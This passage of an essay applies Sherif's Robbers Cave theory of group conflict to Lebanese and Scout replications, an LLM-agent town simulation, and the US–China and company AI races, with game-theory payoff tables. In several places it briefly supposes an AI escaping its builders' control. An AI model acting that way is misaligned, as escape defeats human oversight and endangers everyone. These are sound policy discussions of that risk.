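Events in the week before the Robbers Cave tournament give some support to both views. On the sixth day, before the Rattlers knew another group existed, three of them found paper cups, probably the Rattlers' own, at their hideout and were indignant that "outsiders" had been there. Later, when the staff said another group wanted to challenge them, the boys answered that the others had "got a nerve" and that the Rattlers would issue the challenge first. Sherif and colleagues themselves observe that once an in-group took shape, its members tended to treat everyone else as an out-group.

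The Eagles reacted differently. When the staff told them about the other group, three days before the end of the first stage, nobody commented. The next day one boy mentioned seeing a stranger across the grounds, and again nobody responded. Their interest grew only when they heard the Rattlers playing ball and began to think about a game. Even the Rattlers' early resentment was mostly about possessions, such as "our" baseball diamond and a swimming hole they didn't want the others using. So knowing about another group was not always enough to provoke hostility, but resentment could begin well before there was a prize.

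### Other boys, other groups

Nobody is likely to repeat the camps exactly, because a university ethics board would refuse such a study today. Sherif never told the boys they had been in an experiment. Their parents knew the camp was for research, but the researchers had promised them a "wholesome cooperative living experience", as Bazar reports, and had not mentioned conflict. Sherif and his co-authors also doubted how far their results applied. They would have preferred older subjects and cautioned that quarrels between eleven-year-olds at a camp could not be as grim or as lasting as those between adults.

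The psychologist Lutfy Diab largely repeated the study in the 1960s with 18 boys at a camp near Beirut. Both of his groups, the Blue Ghosts and the Red Genies, included Christians and Muslims. Despite Lebanon's sectarian divisions, serious hostility developed between the teams rather than between the religions. It became so intense that Diab could not go on to the reconciliation stage, so his study supports Sherif's account of how conflict starts but doesn't test his account of how it ends.

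Andrew Tyerman and Christopher Spencer (1983) studied English Boy Scouts at their annual camp and got a different result. The boys knew one another well and had friends across the four competing patrols. The competition stayed friendly, and the scouts still thought of themselves as one troop. Platow and Hunter see the same process here as at Middle Grove. The scouts are better evidence for it, because their friendships were years old and nobody had tried to break them up. Competition seems to be much more dangerous between groups that have no other ties.

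Sherif's remedy has limits too. Stephen Worchel, Virginia Andreoli and Robert Folger (1977) had pairs of groups compete, cooperate or work separately, then gave each pair a joint task rigged to succeed or fail. Success made the groups like each other more, whatever their history. After failure, only the groups that had competed liked each other less. At Robbers Cave every joint effort succeeded, because the staff had staged the problems and could fix them whenever they chose. The experiment therefore could not show what happens when former rivals try to solve a problem together and fail.

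Some researchers now study conflict with artificial agents, which avoids the ethical problem. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (December 2025) simulated 25 characters in a virtual town for three days, divided them into two arbitrary groups and used a language model to choose their actions. The researchers continually gave the characters statements of realistic threat, such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B", or of symbolic threat, which concerned their traditions. In a model of hostile acts per hour, the coefficients were 0.33 for realistic threat, 0.16 for symbolic threat and −0.15 for their interaction. Symbolic threat therefore added only 0.01 when realistic threat was already present.

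Such a simulation can separate two kinds of threat that nearly always occur together in real conflicts, without frightening anyone. But it skips the first step in Sherif's causal chain, in which competition for something scarce makes people feel threatened. The researchers simply told the characters how they felt. A language model has also learned from human writing about conflict, so it may reproduce what people say about threatened groups rather than what such groups do. The researchers chose a family of models with fewer restraints on hostile behaviour, much as Harvey had chosen athletic boys. They recommend using simulations alongside human studies, not in place of them.

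They also found that friendly or neutral contact between the groups was followed by less hostility. This does not contradict the food fights at Robbers Cave, because the measure of contact left out hostile encounters. The researchers did not control who met whom, so the characters who met peacefully may have been less hostile to begin with.

Van Lange and Bergmann (2026), in *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups*, review decades of research and propose a model that accommodates both Tajfel's findings and Sherif's. They argue that two individuals cooperate fairly easily because they can return favours, empathise with each other and feel safe together. Members of groups often intuitively mistrust outsiders from the start and favour their own side. When the other group experiences this favouritism, it gains evidence for its own distrust. Negative interdependence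 and perceived threat can then turn a poor relationship into open hostility, and sometimes hatred.

The model combines earlier work, and its authors have not yet tested it as a whole. It gives competition a smaller role than Sherif did. In the model, competition makes mistrust between groups much worse but does not necessarily start it. If that is right, ending a contest would remove a major cause of hostility but still leave the groups with little reason to trust each other.

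## Applying the theory to the AI race between countries and companies

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. He considers both barely controlled, constrained only by money and physical limits. Governments and companies are groups in Sherif's sense, though they are far larger than the groups of eleven boys at Robbers Cave, and most of their members never meet the other side. Sherif's theory helps to explain these races to the extent that the rivals' goals are incompatible. His remedy of superordinate goals could help only if the rivals need each other for something they badly want.

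### Sherif in the AI debate

People often make arguments about the AI race that resemble Sherif's, but they seldom mention him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, retold the camp study in *The Robbers Cave Experiment* (2007), an essay that does not discuss AI. He presents the faked water shortage as a case of an "Outside Enemy", because the staff had mentioned vandals, and jokes at the end that humanity's second-greatest need may be a supervillain. This reading replaces Sherif's remedy, a shared goal, with one he rejected, a common enemy. The boys had to clear a blocked tap rather than fight vandals, and another of their shared problems, a stalled truck, involved no villain.

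In the comments on the essay, one reader wondered in passing whether a rogue AI could be the outside threat that unites humanity, and decided it could not, because it would either destroy itself or kill everyone too quickly. The remark concerns a common enemy rather than a superordinate goal.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an evaluation of ethical guidelines for AI, argues that the AI race can become global cooperation only if people stop thinking in terms of in-groups and out-groups. It cites the philosopher Jacques Derrida on the danger of such thinking. Sherif would probably have objected that this gets the order wrong. In his account, incompatible goals make people see the other group as an enemy, so they are unlikely to stop seeing it that way while the contest continues.

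### What the countries compete for

Military advantage is the clearest case of negative interdependence, because one country can be ahead only if the other is behind. Market share works the same way at any moment, although a growing market can bring both countries more sales. Employers also compete for skilled engineers, who can usually work for only one employer at a time.

Advanced chips are scarce in China partly because the United States restricts their sale. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the best chip that Chinese buyers could license in November 2026 was the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia. The US Commerce Department had just tightened the rules again to cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary,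 said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply. In Sherif's terms, export controls are an obstacle one group deliberately puts in another's way. The theory predicts that they will cause resentment whether or not they achieve their military purpose.

Other things are not scarce. A method of testing whether a model is safe is just as useful to American engineers when Chinese engineers have it too. Even the wish to lead doesn't have to exclude anyone. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing the race back to a plan that China's State Council published in 2017, but the plan's goal was to become a world leader in AI by 2030, which two countries can both be.

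### The case for racing and its critics

The US government's AI action plan of July 2025 was titled "Winning the AI Race". A year later, Donald Trump told reporters that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period" (Greminger, 2026, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*). Drexel, in *Promethean Rivalry*, argues at greater length that the stakes are real, comparing the contest to the nuclear arms race and the space race. If AI transforms military power as nuclear weapons did, a country that falls behind may be unable to defend itself, and calling the contest something other than a race will not change that.

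*The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) disputes the plan's premise that the race has one finish line and one victor, arguing that the two countries are not converging on the same path to leadership. If that is right, their goals are less incompatible than the plan supposes. Transformer goes further and argues that the race story may rest on basic misconceptions about what China is trying to do, and that it is damaging international cooperation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the narrower claim that, so far, only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

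The rivalry may still be real, since China could compete hard for chips, customers and military advantage without describing superintelligence as the prize. Framing AI as a race can also help to create one. Werner (2024) argued in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that talk of "us versus them" wins support from the American government but gives China a reason to join the race.

Campbell held that a falsely perceived threat has much the same effects as a real one, so whether American and Chinese aims really clash matters little for predicting hostility. It matters more for choosing a remedy. If Americans have mainly misread China's aims, accurate information might calm them, although Sherif expected hostile groups to discount favourable facts about each other. If the aims do clash, accurate information would confirm the threat.

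### When safety is a superordinate goal

Greminger wants the two countries to become allies against an AI catastrophe. Castro (2025) asks for less in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, an opinion piece in the state-owned China Daily. He expects the countries to keep competing for leadership but says they should treat AI safety as "a shared goal", like the safety of nuclear reactors. A country can do a lot to make its own reactors safe without its rival's help, so much of this work is a shared goal but not a superordinate one. Preventing harm that crosses borders requires both countries to act, because one country's precautions do not protect it from the other's accidents.

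A superordinate goal has to be compelling to both sides and out of reach for either one alone. Avoiding a catastrophe seems easily compelling enough, though a government that thinks the catastrophe unlikely might still care more about winning. Whether the goal seems out of reach for one side alone depends on what each government believes. If American leaders thought they could build superintelligence first, keep it under control and then protect themselves from everyone else's, they would see no need for China's help and would treat winning as their safety policy. Bessent reasoned roughly this way in November 2026, when he said that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

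Some opponents of racing argue that this belief is mistaken on its own terms, because the assumption that makes winning seem necessary also makes racing dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power, then a country about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack first. A system that powerful would also be disastrous if its builders could not control it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists three ways the race could end badly for the United States. The country could lose, it could provoke a war that might turn nuclear, or AI itself could win and "all humanity loses".

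Safety becomes a superordinate goal mainly because of the third danger, that whatever a country builds will escape its control. A country that fears losing the race can respond by going faster, but going faster is no answer to this danger. AI Impacts, a research group, compares the situation to a "Trojan horse race", in which each city hurries to pull a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies get one, and nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The cities are certainly racing, but that doesn't mean racing is good for them. The argument persuades only those who think there may well be soldiers inside. A government that puts the chance of losing control at one in a thousand can accept the rest of the argument and still race.

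Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, have proposed a joint US–China laboratory. It would make the two governments depend on each other for the work, so they would not first have to agree about how dangerous AI is. They would need each other if, say, one country supplied chips that its partner could not make, and the partner supplied engineers or electricity that the first country could not spare.

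It would be difficult to keep the two governments dependent on each other. If either also ran a secret national project, or could take the laboratory's results home and finish the work alone, the joint effort would be at best a shared goal rather than a superordinate one, and perhaps only a convenient way to learn from a rival. The United States would also have to share the kind of chips it now withholds. Failure could also make relations worse, as it did when Worchel and his colleagues had previously competing groups work together on a task rigged to fail.

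### Racing without hostility

The main objection to using Sherif's theory here is that incentives alone can make governments and companies race. The Rattlers raided a cabin because they were furious, but a company can release a model too early without any ill feeling toward its competitors. If the objection is right, reducing hostility might not end a race.

The objection is easiest to state as a game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, describe the race to human-level AI as one in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. Babic and Wong (2026), in an essay in Fortune, liken the race to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.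 Each hunter prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. Babic and Wong want the two countries to look for common ground instead of trying to win at any cost.

With invented payoffs, the two games look like this for countries A and B.

| What the countries do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| A races, B holds back | 4 to A, 0 to B | 2 to A, 0 to B |
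| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 3*p* points from holding back and

4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1

from racing. Racing is therefore better by exactly one point, however much A trusts B. In the stag hunt, racing brings only

2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = *p* + 1,

so A should hold back whenever 3*p* is greater than *p* + 1, which means whenever it thinks B more likely than not to do the same. Here trust settles the matter, and hostility could wreck an agreement that both countries want.

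The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ here only in what a country gains by racing alone, which depends on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose each country gets 3 points if both hold back, while a lone racer gets 4 points if it keeps control of its AI and nothing if it loses control. If the risk of losing control is above 25%, racing alone is worth less than 3 points on average, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. At even odds, for example, racing alone is worth 2 points. Real governments have no such table, but the example shows how two people who agree about human nature can still disagree about whether talks are worthwhile, because they disagree about the odds of an accident. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues along these lines that self-interest could drive countries toward a moratorium on superintelligence.

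The objection is strong against anyone who hopes that friendlier relations alone will slow the race, but weaker against Sherif, whose remedy never relied on friendliness. The boys cleared the tap because they were thirsty, even though they still disliked each other. A superordinate goal changes what people stand to gain, and friendlier feelings come later, if they come at all. For AI, that would mean changing the incentives first, for instance with inspections that make it hard to race in secret.

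### The US–China talks

According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. This fits Sherif's view that leaders in a conflict lose support if they move too openly toward the other side. But Trump's own explanation is simpler. He said he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

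That month he and Xi Jinping nevertheless agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but reports that the disputes over AI chips remained unresolved. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI always under human control. The next day Bessent said both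 leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The alert channel comes closest to Sherif's idea of a superordinate goal. Neither country can count on finding out quickly about an accident in the other's systems unless the other reports it. The agreement on military decisions is similar, because each country can keep people in charge of its own weapons but is safe from a war started by machines only if its rival does the same. Both goals are small, as was the task of clearing a tap at Robbers Cave.

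But the boys worked side by side and saw the water run. Few Americans or Chinese will ever see the alert channel in use, and it will carry very little if all goes well. The timing also differs, because the Robbers Cave staff introduced the first superordinate goal after the tournament had ended, whereas the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The camp study therefore provides no evidence about whether such goals reduce hostility while the contest continues.

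### Rival companies

AI companies compete for customers, investors, researchers and chips. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that this competition could become a race to the bottom on safety. It quotes a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and feared that even if one laboratory wanted to be responsible, "others can still cut corners to catch up". This is another example of the prisoner's dilemma, which can arise even when the companies are not hostile to each other.

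There is still hostility, at least between the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest", and that he and Dario Amodei of Anthropic refused to hold hands for a group photograph at a summit. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so the two sides are not strangers, but they parted over a disagreement. The English scouts, whose old friendships kept their competition friendly, may therefore be a poor guide to them. Yet the companies have also tested the safety of each other's models before release. Each can test its own models, so this is cooperation toward a shared goal rather than a superordinate one. The goal becomes superordinate only if the public will not believe a company that tests its own models, because then neither company can reach it alone.

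China can serve as a common enemy for the American companies. According to SiliconSnark's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Just Formed an Alliance* (2026), the three companies announced in April 2026 that they were working together against Chinese companies they accused of training models on the outputs of American ones. SiliconSnark is a humour blog, so its details call for some caution, but the alliance it describes is the kind that Sherif distrusted. The three companies may get on better with one another while adding to the rivalry between the countries.

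A dangerous AI would be an unusual common enemy, because rivals could unite against it without opposing another group of people. Sherif's objection that a common enemy widens the conflict would then largely not apply. However, the rivals are building these systems themselves, and each can easily decide that the dangerous AI is the other's.

Keeping dangerous discoveries secret might suit Sherif's remedy better. If two rival companies' models found the same weakness in a common encryption method, neither company could protect the public by staying silent alone, because the other could still publish the weakness. Each would therefore depend on the other, as Sherif's second condition requires.

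The two companies might still fail to reach this goal even if they cooperate, since a third company with good enough models could find the same weakness and publish it. Keeping quiet also would not give their employees the kind of side-by-side work the boys had at the water tank.
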